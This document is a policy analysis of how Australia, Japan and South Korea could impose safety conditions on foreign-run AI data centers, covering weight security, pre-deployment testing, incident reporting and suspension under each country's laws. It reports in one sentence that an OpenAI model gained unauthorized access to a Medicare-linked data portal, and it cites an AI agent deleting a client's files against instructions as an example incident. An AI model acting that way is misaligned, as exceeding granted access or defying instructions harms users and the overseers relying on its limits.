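Much of this research assumes a developer determined to cheat, because it focuses on international agreements between rivals. A developer with a multi-billion-dollar campus in Queensland has a lot to lose from a false declaration, so the host could probably rely on a declaration before each large run, checked against chip counts and a power meter. The declaration would also include information a meter can't provide, such as the purpose of the run and the data the developer uses.

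### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without its developer's safeguards. A data center can reduce the risk of theft with locked halls, vetted staff, up-to-date software and control over what leaves the network. An inspector can check all of these directly.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send out in about 13 minutes. The answers users receive are mostly text and take up far less space. A host could therefore require a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and test it by trying to send out a large dummy file. The limit would slow a thief and give guards time to notice the theft.

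How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of security, from defenses that stop amateurs to those that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and customer could together keep out most opportunists, which roughly matches RAND's second level, but that ordinary measures were "almost certainly inadequate" against hackers backed by a state. A host would have to choose a level, because a rule that required only "appropriate security" would leave the choice to the developer.

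The United States briefly had rules on this. A January 2025 regulation controlled exports of the weights of closed models (models whose developers don't publish the weights) and set baseline security requirements for certain approved data centers, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The government never enforced the regulation, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

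The data-center operator can't see who has permission to open the model weights. The developer grants that permission, and may give it to hundreds of engineers in other countries. An attacker who steals one engineer's password looks like an employee at work. An inspector would need the developer's access records to check this risk, and even then would learn only about the copy at that site. The same weights may also be stored in another, less secure data center.

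### Safety tests before a model runs

Safety testers try to find out, for example, whether a model would help a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They need access to the model, and the building it runs in makes little difference. A host would therefore get the evidence from the developer or an AI safety institute, and the data center would only have to confirm that the model on its machines is the one that was tested.

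Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a provider couldn't confirm that a developer had run a particular test, or block one particular model, without seeing the customer's code or data. They hoped confidential computing would help, because it lets a chip prove what software it is running without revealing the contents.

For example, a safety institute could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested. The machines in Osaka would compute the fingerprint of whatever file they load and report any mismatch. The operator would never see the weights. But changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, and developers often update their models or compress them to run faster, so the host would have to decide which changes need new tests. The fingerprint also wouldn't cover safeguards outside the weights, such as a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests.

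A test result also depends on how people use the model. With more time to reason, more attempts at a problem or better tools, the same weights can do things that a short test missed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considers whether cloud providers could detect dangerous use by looking for unusually heavy inference. According to the paper, such use probably wouldn't stand out, because ordinary customers also run long, demanding tasks. The host could ask testers to use ample compute and to repeat their tests when the developer gives the model new tools.

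For now, a host would mostly have to rely on documents: a test report, a statement of which model and safeguards it covers, and required reports of any changes. The host could make this condition much stronger by letting its own safety institute test the model before the developer starts serving it from local machines.

### Incident reports and suspension

The data-center operator would notice a break-in, a power failure or a sudden surge of outgoing data, but not a user learning from a model how to make a nerve agent, or an AI agent deleting a client's files against instructions. The developer might see those in its logs or hear about them from a customer. An incident-reporting rule would therefore need to bind both companies, with a separate list of reportable events for each.

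Inspectors can check whether the companies keep logs, who reads them and how quickly a report would reach the regulator. After a known incident, they can compare the developer's account with the operator's records. But if a year passes without reports, inspectors can't easily tell whether there were no incidents or the developer didn't report them.

Suspension is easier to verify. A cloud provider can close an account, and Heim and colleagues rated this highly feasible because providers already do it to customers who break their terms or don't pay. It can also take milder steps, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of machines. A landlord can cut the power or the network connection to a hall, but this is a crude measure. Switching off hundreds of megawatts at once could disturb the electricity grid, so the landlord and the operator should agree on a procedure beforehand. They could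 rehearse it on a small group of machines and time it.

A landlord or provider that shuts down a customer's machines usually can't choose which model to stop. If a hospital and a criminal use different models on the same machines, closing the account cuts off both. The developer can withdraw one model and leave the others running, so the landlord or provider would want an order it can direct to the developer first.

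Suspension may still only delay the developer, which can move its work abroad and resume a half-finished training run there if it has saved a copy. That delay may be enough if the host needs time to investigate.

### What the three schemes examine

The table compares these conditions with the checks in Australia's HCF, Japan's equipment screening and South Korea's cloud verification, including the changes in the NIS's draft.

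| Possible AI condition | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of whoever rents the machines | Nobody on the sanctions list may have access to the facility | Ownership and directors of suppliers, not of a cloud's other customers | Separation of public and private customers |
| Large training runs | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Protection of weights | Site security, staff clearances, ownership and supply chain around government data | Suppliers, tampering and unauthorized access in listed equipment | Separation, encryption and security products for public-sector clouds |
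| Safety tests of models | Not examined | Malicious code and weaknesses in listed equipment | Separate NIS program, outside cloud verification |
| Incident reports | Reports of harmful changes; tighter incident reporting proposed | Suppliers must cooperate if someone suspects tampering | Draft requires that "cyber security activities" remain possible |
| Suspension of service | Loss of certificate and government sales | Order to change or suspend a plan; limited measures after installation | Loss of verification and public-sector sales |

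The existing schemes overlap most with such a condition in how they protect model weights. Locks, guards and encryption protect a model much as they protect tax records, and Australian assessors who can assess a government data hall could also assess an AI developer's. But each scheme applies these protections only to particular systems, which may not include the developer's data hall.

The schemes also treat foreign companies mainly as possible threats. In an AI data center, the foreign developer owns the model weights that need protection, and it may see the host's inspectors and locally hired guards as a risk to them. Both sides would have to agree on who can enter the data hall and what they can copy.

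Officials who check ownership could fairly easily do the same for AI customers. A Japanese ministry could ask a company that rents 50,000 chips the questions on its supplier form, though it would also have to ask about the ultimate parent, as the American rule does. Supply-chain checks are also relevant to AI compute, because a compromised server could leak model weights as well as bank records.

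These checks don't reveal what a developer trains or how its model behaves. The nearest equivalent is Japan's test for malicious code, which looks for code an outsider has hidden in a product. A model can come from a trusted supplier, contain nothing hidden, work as its maker intended and still help someone design a pathogen. Of the bodies that run the three schemes, only the NIS has announced plans to evaluate models for such dangers.

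## Laws that reach data centers without government customers

A host country that wants to set conditions on a private AI campus can also use laws that don't depend on what the government buys, though only some are in force. These laws apply because the country relies on a site, because a foreign company is buying into it, or because of the AI a company offers.

| Law or policy | What brings a company under it | Position in December 2026 |
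|---|---|---|
| Australia: critical infrastructure law | Hosting important data mainly for governments or essential services, or a minister's decision | In force; amendments under discussion |
| Australia: foreign investment law | A foreign company acquires shares, a business or an interest in land | In force |
| Australia: data-center expectations | A proposal for a new or larger data center | Guidance; legislation due in early 2027 |
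| Australia: frontier AI safeguards | Operating in Australia as a frontier AI company | Announced |
| Japan: foreign exchange law | A foreign investor acquires shares or control | In force; most of the 2026 amendment starts by June 2027 |
| Japan: AI law | Providing AI services | In force without penalties; amendment in outline |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developing or offering AI that may affect Korean users | In force; fines mostly deferred |
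| South Korea: foreign investment review | A foreign investor takes control of a sensitive Korean company | In force |

### Critical infrastructure in Australia

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, or SOCI Act, lists data storage and processing among eleven critical sectors, but it probably doesn't cover the A$32 billion Western Downs data center as planned.

A data center counts as critical only if its operator uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve governments, or companies that run other critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids. The service must also involve "business critical data", and the provider must know that it does. A campus that an American developer uses to serve customers around the world would not count, even if those customers included a few Australian banks. The test applies to each "asset", which can be a building or a single computer.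 An operator could therefore have duties for a government enclave but none for the AI halls next door, much as under the HCF.

Global Shield, a policy group, told a recent review of the Act that the Act doesn't properly cover data centers that train and host frontier models. It wants the Act to cover the models as well. The UK government has chosen a simpler test for its data-center rules, which apply to sites of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a site serves only its owner. At 1,440 MW, Western Downs would far exceed both thresholds.

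Australia's minister could close the gap without a new Act. The minister may prescribe more assets, individually or by class, if satisfied that they are critical to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security. The minister must first give the state governments concerned at least 28 days to comment, or less in urgent cases. The minister may also privately declare an asset critical.

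An AI campus may not meet that condition, because Australia would be largely unaffected if a site serving users overseas shut down. A dangerous model might make the site a threat to national security without making the site critical to it. The minister could, however, cite *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on AI infrastructure from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The paper calls data centers "critical infrastructure for the modern economy" and investment in them essential to national security.

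Once the Act covers a site, the government can find out which companies operate it, where they are incorporated, and who holds at least 10% of it or otherwise influences it. The operator must report cyber incidents and, for most kinds of asset, run a program to manage risks. The Act measures a hazard by its effect on the asset's availability, integrity and reliability, and on the confidentiality of information stored there. That would include the theft of model weights, which are stored information, but not harm that users do elsewhere with a model's help.

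The minister can also order an owner or operator to take or stop an action if there is a risk of conduct "prejudicial to security". The Department of Home Affairs factsheet *The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* adds that the minister can do this only if the company has failed to fix the problem cooperatively and no other regulatory framework can enforce a fix. An order to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service would fit these conditions well. An order to test a model for biological risks would be harder to justify, and the minister would lose that option once an AI regulator had the power to require the test.

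Today the SOCI Act could support a condition on weight security, but only after the minister had brought the site under the Act. Jill Slay's independent review, delivered early this year, found the law too complex and its enforcement weak, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. Home Affairs accepted all six recommendations in principle and proposed changes to the minister's power to give directions. It also proposed widening the definition of a cyber incident to include AI and automated systems, according to the law firm Maddocks. These proposals would mostly give the government more power over companies that the Act already covers.

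### A lease as a foreign investment

Australian foreign investment law treats a long lease of land as an acquisition, so it can apply to a tenant like Anthropic as well as to the company that buys the site. The Treasurer, advised by the Foreign Investment Review Board, can approve the investment, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The usual test is whether the investment is contrary to the national interest, a term the legislation doesn't define.

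That makes it the most flexible of the Australian laws in force. A Treasurer could plausibly approve a lease on condition that the developer secures its model weights to a stated level and reports serious incidents to the AI Safety Institute. The condition would bind the developer directly, whereas the SOCI Act mainly binds whoever owns or operates the site. A more ambitious condition would require the developer to let the institute test models before they run there, which is arguable because the national-interest test is broad.

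If the Treasurer approves a 20-year lease without a safety condition, adding one later would be much harder. A developer that rents machines by the hour from Amazon acquires no land, so it may not need approval.

Australia's Treasurers seldom publish the conditions they attach to approvals, and no public condition on a data center appears to concern AI safety. The closest documented commitment is Anthropic's memorandum with the Australian government, which has no legal effect. The Treasurer could make some of the memorandum's promises enforceable by approving the lease on the condition that they are kept.

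### From expectations to law in Australia

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), released in March, calls for new projects to serve the national interest, use clean energy, use water carefully, create local jobs, and support research. Operators should protect sensitive data and prevent unauthorized access. Large providers should offer computing to local start-ups and researchers on favorable terms. The document does not call for anyone to test models for dangerous abilities.

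The law firm Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* notes that these expectations were guidance. To encourage compliance, federal regulators give priority to applications from projects that closely match them, and energy-hungry projects that don't match lose that priority. This gives developers who want fast approval an incentive to comply, but only until they have their approvals. Western Downs, for example, has already cleared its federal environmental check.

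On 15 July the government announced that it would replace guidance with mandatory rules. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised Australian Standards for AI that would build on the expectations, in *AI in Australia's interests*. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is drafting them, and the government expects to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

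The September consultation paper sets out requirements for large data centers on energy, water, costs to the public, local communities and skills. Separate conditions for AI training cover safety and security, local research, and the treatment of writers and artists. *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) reports that the energy and water standards would start at 30 MW. That threshold would exempt the average Australian data center but include every building at Western Downs.

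Dividing the rules this way could leave out Western Downs, the site that prompted much of the interest. If it only runs finished models, as Reuters' source said, it would have to meet the standards on electricity and water but might be exempt from conditions that apply only to training. Yet weights stolen from an inference site are as useful to a thief as weights stolen from a training site.

Copyright law gives Australia some additional leverage over AI training. *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, an article in The Strategist, proposes a permit for companies that train AI there. A company would pay a fee, let Australian rights holders opt out, follow the data-center expectations and accept "other conditions of national interest". In return, it would get legal certainty about copyright and help getting connected to power faster. Australia could add safety conditions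 to such a permit fairly easily, because the company would be asking for something valuable. But a company that found the conditions too demanding could train its model abroad, for example in Texas, and import the finished model.

The government's November plan would cover frontier AI companies operating in Australia, wherever they train their models. In June an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review after the company reported the incident. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator for these companies. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls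 throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework.

These duties cover most of what a host would want from frontier compute, and they would bind the developer, which has the evidence. The regulator could impose significant penalties, and the review also recommended criminal penalties for the worst non-compliance.

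The reach of these duties will depend largely on how parliament defines "operating in Australia". A developer that sells subscriptions in Melbourne clearly operates in Australia. The definition should also cover a company that has a campus in Queensland but serves only foreign customers from it. Otherwise, Australia would have no authority over some of the machines on its own soil. None of these duties is binding until the legislation passes.

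### Share purchases in Japan

Japan screens foreign investors under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA). An investor generally has to notify the government before buying 1% or more of a listed company in a designated sector, though many investors qualify for an exemption.

In 2025 the finance ministry proposed to end the exemption for investors who must help a foreign government collect information. The lawyers Matsumoto, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Revision to the Exemption Scheme for Prior Notification*, assumed that the main target was China, whose intelligence law requires such help. But they pointed out that other countries can also demand data from companies, as the United States can under its CLOUD Act, so the proposal's wording might cover many more investors.

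Parliament then amended FEFTA more thoroughly, and the government promulgated the changes on 5 June 2026. CISTEC's *外為法改正（対内直接投資管理制度の見直し）* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese center on security trade controls, explains the new procedure for measures that reduce risk:

1. In its notification, the investor describes what it will do to remove any danger to national security. It might promise, for example, to stay out of certain management decisions.
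2. The investor can revise these measures while it waits for approval. If it does so near the end of the waiting period, officials get up to 14 days from receiving the revision to review it.
3. If the measures seem inadequate, ministers can recommend changes and then order them.
4. After the purchase, the investor must notify the government before changing what it promised.
5. If it breaks the promise, ministers can order it to sell its shares or take other steps.

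This gives Japan a condition that lasts as long as the investment and carries a much heavier potential penalty than ESPA's fine of 1 million yen. An investor that had promised to keep a data center's security staff independent could lose its stake for interfering with them.

The amendment also covers indirect purchases, which ESPA's supplier form does not. If a company takes half or more of the votes in a foreign firm that holds Japanese shares, the purchase can now count as an investment in Japan. In sectors outside the designated list, ministers will be able to question an investor after the investment and, if national security requires it, order the investor to sell. The government's advisory council suggested limiting this power to especially risky investors with stakes of at least 10%, and to investments made in roughly the past five years.

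On 29 June the government set up a Japan Foreign Investment Committee to coordinate reviews. The finance ministry and the National Security Secretariat co-chair it, and its other main members are the foreign ministry, the industry ministry and the defense acquisition agency. None of them specializes in testing AI, but the amended law requires ministers to consult other agencies when they need to establish whether an investment affects national security.

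A FEFTA measure could probably require protection for model weights, since a hostile state that stole them might use them against Japan. Ministers seem less likely to demand evaluations of a model's behavior, because the law deals with the effects of foreign ownership on national security. Most of the amendment has also not yet taken effect.

The bigger obstacle for a site like the one in Osaka is that the contract alone would not trigger a review, because Anthropic, as NTT Data's customer, would rent computing from a Japanese company without buying shares in it. The ministers could step in if Anthropic bought shares in the company that owned the site.

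There is no well-known case of Japan imposing FEFTA conditions on a data center, but it has pressed a company to change a cloud arrangement by other means. In 2024, after intruders had reached users' data through a contractor of Naver's cloud business, the communications ministry told LY Corporation, which runs the Line messaging app, to separate its systems from Naver's and review Naver's influence as a shareholder. This was administrative guidance, which isn't legally binding, but Japanese companies usually follow it, and LY began separating the systems.

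### Penalties for Japan's AI law

Japan's AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes the use of AI. The government can investigate providers and give them guidance, but has little power if they ignore it. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the government's authority and introduce penalties, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026). The bill would also require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji believes the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

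If parliament passes the bill, Japan will have a duty on frontier developers that applies whether they own shares, rent data halls or have no machines in the country. But the duty is narrow. A developer might have to stop users from turning its model into a hacking tool, but the reported outline doesn't mention biological weapons, the size of training runs or the security of weights. Under present law, a ministry could ask a developer about these matters and might well get an answer, but it couldn't make a safety condition binding. Jiji gives no amounts for the bill's penalties.

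### The AI Basic Act in South Korea

South Korea is the only one of the three countries with binding safety duties for frontier models already in force. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the country's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January. Article 32 covers "high-performance" AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI and that a system can fall under both sets of rules.

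An AI system generally counts as high-performance if its training reaches 10^26 operations and it also meets criteria about risk. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which describes the draft rules, a company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, manage incidents, and submit the results to the government. The threshold counts training operations wherever they took place, so a model trained outside South Korea can also qualify.

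The Act binds companies in the AI business, including foreign ones whose systems may affect users in Korea. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* distinguishes developers, which create and provide AI, from businesses that use AI in their own products or services. A company that only supplies data halls and electricity seems to be neither. Amazon might come under the Act if it offered AI models to Korean customers, but probably not if it only rented out chips.

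Korea's authority under the Act depends very little on where a developer's machines are. A developer with Korean users has the same duties whether it runs its models in Ulsan or Oregon. This helps Korea as a host, because a developer can't escape the rules by moving its machines abroad. But if a developer trained a powerful model at Ulsan and used it only for its own research, it might argue that it hadn't provided the model to anyone. This gap could matter because developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

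A foreign company without a Korean address may have to appoint a domestic representative. The US International Trade Administration lists three thresholds, and meeting any one is enough: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months. Any leading developer would meet the first. According to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the representative is legally responsible for answering the government's questions and handling safety reports. The representative may need to get those answers from engineers outside Korea.

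The science ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. The fine for ignoring a corrective order, refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won (about $21,000), less than a high-end AI chip can cost. A developer would worry more about losing the Korean market or the government's goodwill than about the fine.

For now, the government is hardly using even these powers. During a grace period of at least a year, ending in January 2027 at the earliest, it is deferring both fines and investigations except in exceptional cases. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* reports that ministry documents describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The delay gives companies time to learn a new law, but it also leaves officials with little experience in judging the quality of developers'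 risk assessments.

The Act already imposes duties on risk assessment and incident reporting, so it could support a condition on either today. The ministry would have trouble adding a rule about the data center itself, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, because it would first have to show that the rule fell under the developer's safety duties.

Foreign investment review helps Korea less because it mainly covers foreigners who take control of existing Korean companies with sensitive technology or secrets. If SK Telecom owns the Ulsan data center and a foreign developer rents part of it, the developer has not taken control of a Korean company. A bid for SK Telecom itself could be reviewed, but a developer that needs computing has no reason to make one.

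Korea could attach conditions when it approved Google's map exports because Google couldn't lawfully take the data abroad without the government's consent. The conditions concerned the maps, not Google's cloud. A developer that rents machines in Ulsan needs no comparable permission for its models.

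## Testing each scheme on a foreign AI data center

Suppose a local company builds a data center that can supply 500 MW to computers, and a foreign AI developer rents all of it. The local company provides the building, power, cooling and guards. The developer installs its own chips and uses them to train models and serve customers. Whether Australia's HCF, Japan's ESPA or South Korea's cloud verification applies depends almost entirely on who those customers are.

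The Australian company NEXTDC has planned something close to this in Sydney. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum to use NEXTDC's S7 campus, where planning documents show nine buildings with up to 612 MW (Oladimeji, 2026, *NextDC Unveils 612MW S7 Data Centre, OpenAI Stargate Set to Be Customer*). NEXTDC also wants government, defense and financial customers (TechInformed, *NEXTDC partners with OpenAI on Sydney AI campus*), so a single campus could have every kind of customer considered below. The campus's timing is uncertain. In October, NEXTDC paused every new project and land purchase "for the foreseeable future", and its shares fell 42% (Ganglani, 2026, *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value*).

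### Three sets of customers

| The developer's customers | Australia's HCF | Japan's ESPA | South Korea's cloud verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the host country | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A ministry with sensitive data | Applies to whoever sells the hosting; covers owners, guards, clearances and supply chain | Does not apply, because ministries are not designated operators | Applies to the cloud that processes the data; covers location, separate hardware and encryption |
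| A bank or power company | Does not apply | Applies to the customer if the AI is part of a critical facility; covers suppliers and precautions | Does not apply to a private bank; probably applies to a state-controlled power company |

Because the tenant has no local customers, officials could get involved only through the landlord's other business. Sean names Australian Data Centres as a partner in the Western Downs campus, and InnovationAus listed the same company among the first three to be certified Strategic, which means it has signed a Deed with the government. But certificates cover particular services and facilities, so a certified company's stake doesn't by itself bring the campus under the HCF. If the campus changed the company's strategic direction, Home Affairs might expect a report and ask who would look after the government's data halls, but it would have little reason to ask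 what the tenant was training in Queensland.

If a ministry is a customer, whether anyone at the site needs a certificate depends on how the ministry buys. An Australian ministry could subscribe to the developer's chatbot as online software, which is exempt from certification for now. It could also use a copy of the model on a certified cloud such as Amazon's, and none of its data would then enter the 500 MW site. Someone at the site needs a certificate only if the ministry's sensitive data goes there, and certifying an enclave is enough. An enclave with 64 H100 chips would draw about 90 kilowatts, less than 0.02% of the site's power. South Korea's draft rules would lead to much the same result, with 64 chips reserved for public bodies and the rest of the site outside the verification.

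A Japanese ministry's purchase doesn't trigger ESPA. A purchase by the public body that operates Japan's health-record and prescription systems could, if the government designates that body under the June 2026 amendment.

A Japanese bank has to file only if it builds the model into equipment that the government screens. It does not have to file if staff only use the model to draft letters. If the bank uses the model to approve or block transfers, the model becomes part of its deposit and transfer system, and the bank must report on the developer's shareholders, directors and sales to foreign governments. Under the draft order on data centers, the bank would also have to name the landlord and give the site's address. The financial regulator could recommend stronger precautions or a different supplier, and then order the bank to comply. It could not give orders to the landlord, and it would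 have no authority over the rest of the site's 500 MW.

South Korea's main power company, Korea Electric Power Corporation, is state-controlled and would probably count as a public body, so its purchases would resemble a ministry's. In Australia, a privately owned power company is outside the HCF, and the critical infrastructure law would cover the data center only if the center mainly served such companies or governments.

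### Safety terms in Australian certification

The three extensions considered from here on are analysis, not government proposals, although some of them build on reforms that governments have published. The Australian one relies on the state's position as a customer:

1. Federal agencies buy AI services.
2. A buyer can refuse a supplier that hasn't tested its models or doesn't protect their weights.
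3. The HCF already has a contract, assessors and regular reports, which could carry such terms.
4. Developers want government business enough to accept them.
5. A developer that accepts them for the government's sake will also follow them in the rest of its work.

As a buyer, the government has the right to choose its hosting providers. The Department of Home Affairs describes the HCF as making hosting comply with rules on sovereignty, ownership and supply chains "as well as requirements set by the Australian Government", which is a very broad category. No statute created the HCF, so it has no statutory purpose that a safety requirement could exceed.

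The government would have to revise the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), which binds agencies, and the Deed, which binds providers. Both are already changing. The Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) says this year's edition "enables future reforms" to the HCF. The department will also move existing providers onto the revised Deed, so a safety term added now would reach them as part of that change. Adding one in 2028 would require another round of negotiation.

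An agency that loads a model onto its own systems has an ordinary buyer's interest in whether someone could steal the weights, tamper with them, or trick the model into attacking the network. According to Gliddon, the HCF's controls already extend to "cyber and technology dependencies", and reliance on one developer's model is surely such a dependency. A skeptic could object that the HCF exists to protect government data, which has nothing to do with a model's knowledge of pathogens, but that objection fails for terms that address the agency's own security.

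Tests for biological weapons are harder to fit in. The government could still refuse to buy from companies that skip them, as it might refuse a contractor with a poor safety record elsewhere. But the less a term relates to the agency's own risks, the more it looks like regulation that parliament never passed, and the harder it would be for Australia to defend under procurement rules that forbid unnecessary obstacles to trade.

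The HCF also binds data-center and cloud providers, which can't be held responsible for another company's model. To cover developers, the government would need to add a category for AI services, end the exemption for online software, and have the developer sign its own Deed. The AI Safety Institute would have to do the testing, because the department's assessors know about physical security and ownership, not AI models. No new company can register until the current reforms are finished, so even a willing developer would have to wait.

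Whether a developer would follow the terms in the rest of its work depends on what the terms cover. It can meet a requirement for vetted guards or a limit on outgoing data in the government's enclave while running its other halls differently. But a testing requirement covers the model itself, so if the institute tests a model before a ministry uses it, the findings are just as relevant to the copies serving private customers, provided those copies have the same safeguards.

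The developer could avoid even that by selling the government an older or specially restricted model and keeping the strongest one for everyone else. The Deed could address this by requiring the developer to tell the institute whenever it trains or runs a more capable model in Australia than the one it sells to agencies. That would be an unusual term in a hosting contract, but not much more unusual than asking who supplies the water. The developer could refuse to sign, and its decision would depend on how much the sale is worth to it.

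### AI systems and data centers in Japan's screening

Japan's ESPA review is compulsory for designated operators, whether or not they want to sell to the government, and takes place before equipment enters service. Parliament has already extended the law to ports and medical services, so it could presumably add AI data centers. A ministry could then examine the 500 MW site before it opened.

Different parts of that plan need different legal instruments:

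| Change | Instrument | Who would have to file |
|---|---|---|
| List AI models as components of critical facilities | Ministerial order | Existing designated operators, such as banks |
| Bring cloud businesses in under telecommunications | Cabinet order, if the Act's wording of that sector allows it | Large cloud providers; probably not a landlord that rents out halls |
| Make AI data centers or AI development a sector | Statute | The landlord or the developer |
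| Let ministers object to harm done with a model | Statute | Whichever company the new sector covers |

Parliament added the ports sector by statute, for example, and left a ministerial order to specify the equipment. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act to Partially Amend the Act on the Promotion*, the order was expected to name the terminal operation system, the software that plans where containers go on ships and on the quay.

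MLex's *Japanese cabinet approves draft bill to amend Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026) records that the cabinet approved the medical services bill on 19 March 2026. Parliament passed it less than 12 weeks later, but screening of that sector can start as late as December 2027, 21 months after the cabinet's approval. On the same schedule, a data-center bill that the cabinet approved in March 2027 could lead to its first reviews in December 2028. The Osaka site may start partial operation that year, so if the law again exempted equipment already in service, a developer could fill the site's first halls before screening started.

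This site is probably not essential. If it served only foreign customers, it could shut down for a month with little effect on Japan beyond the landlord's lost income. Japanese companies may well come to depend on AI as they do on payment systems, which could be a reason to designate AI data centers. But a designation based on dependence would cover sites with many Japanese users and exclude a site with none, however dangerous its models were.

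The risk test is a bigger obstacle because it covers only interference from abroad with the service itself. If AI computing became an essential service, the law would protect its continuity, but someone who used a model to help make a weapon wouldn't interrupt the service. Even the theft of model weights might fall outside the test, since a thief can copy them while the service runs normally.

The model itself might also escape review. If parliament designated the developer, it would have to file for its servers, network equipment and chips, because it buys them from others. But ESPA exempts what an operator makes for itself, apart from certain purchased components, and the developer makes its own model. The filing could therefore name the directors of suppliers such as Nvidia but include no information about the model.

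Parliament could solve all this by adding a second risk test, for serious harm that a model might do to people in Japan or elsewhere, and by removing the exemption for self-made models. That would amount to a new law that borrows ESPA's procedure. The procedure is worth borrowing, though developers would object that they update their models far more often than grid companies replace control systems. The law could exempt small updates, as ESPA exempts replacement components that leave a system's functions unchanged, but somebody would first have to test each new version of a model to know what had changed.

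Listing models as components is a more modest step and needs only ministerial orders. A bank that built a foreign model into its transfer system would have to name the developer, describe how it had tested the model for tampering, and explain what would happen if the developer withdrew the service. The Act's purpose clearly allows this, because a manipulated model could stop payments. Listing would improve the security of banks and power grids, but it would not constrain a developer operating in Osaka that sold to neither.

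### One South Korean review for clouds and models

The NIS will verify every new public-sector cloud from July 2027 and is also building a program to evaluate AI. A provider that wants to offer a foreign model to a ministry will already be giving the NIS documents about its cloud. The case for combining the reviews is that the NIS could test the model at the same time and give the ministry one answer on whether the whole service was safe to buy.

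For public purchases, the government could revise a guideline to require a test for any model that processes sensitive data, and it would not need a new statute. Digital Today reports that the government is carrying out the present reform by revising guidelines and other rules.

But a combined review would carry over the draft's exemption for AI services that handle only public information, so even a very capable model could go untested. The NIS could fix this by keeping separate certificates for the cloud and the model. A ministry that only wanted newspapers summarized could then buy from an unverified cloud, but the model would still have to be tested.

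Having two certificates would also help with the problem of legal purpose. The provision that Ko and colleagues identify as CSAP's basis covers certifying the security of cloud services. Testing whether a ministry's chatbot leaks personal records fits that purpose. But a model's ability to help with a pathogen doesn't make the underlying cloud less secure, so a provider that the NIS rejected for that reason would have good grounds to complain. The NIS could more easily justify testing for that ability under its planned work with the AI Safety Institute on weapons threats. The government would need a purchasing rule to make a pass compulsory for public purchases, and its legal position would be stronger if parliament wrote that rule into the AI Basic Act.

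Cloud providers would object that the government has just spent years merging two reviews and should not add another. The objection is weaker if the developer takes the test instead of each cloud. If four clouds offer the same model, the NIS has to verify all four, but the institute needs to test the model only once. The developer would apply for the model's certificate, and each cloud would show that it was running the approved version.

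If American developers wouldn't give the NIS a model without its safeguards, the institute could test the model on the developer's own machines and send the NIS only the results, so the NIS wouldn't receive the weights or most of the method. The United States might still call the extra test a trade barrier. Korea could answer that objection better if it also applied the test to Naver and accepted results from other countries' safety institutes.

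Even with all these changes, the scheme would not cover the 500 MW site if it had no customer, because the developer would not want a certificate and so the NIS would have no application to refuse.

### What a developer would lose by declining

A 500 MW site costs about A$6 billion to A$11 billion, excluding chips. Scaling the A$32 billion Western Downs campus down to 500 MW gives A$11.1 billion. The Osaka project costs up to 1 trillion yen (about A$9 billion) for up to 500 MW. Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton, in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, give A$7 billion for the OpenAI site at S7, or roughly A$6 billion when scaled to 500 MW.

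These prices almost certainly don't include the computers. 500 MW would power about 357,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, and at an assumed price of US$30,000 each, they would cost US$10.7 billion, or about A$15.5 billion. The table estimates the site's annual cost, using the highest of the three building prices.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A$11.1 billion over 20 years | A$0.56 billion |
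| Chips | A$15.5 billion over 5 years | A$3.10 billion |
| Electricity | Full power all year at A$80 per megawatt-hour | A$0.35 billion |
| Total | | About A$4.0 billion |

For comparison, Amazon Web Services' contract with the whole Australian government was worth a little over A$283 million in late 2021. Even if agencies had spent all of that in one year, it would have covered only 7% of the site's annual cost. The figure is five years old and covers one provider, and total federal cloud spending is certainly larger now. But that provider is the market leader and sells every kind of cloud service, while an AI developer would win only part of the market. If agencies spent three times as much in a year with one developer, that would still cover only about a fifth of the site's annual cost.

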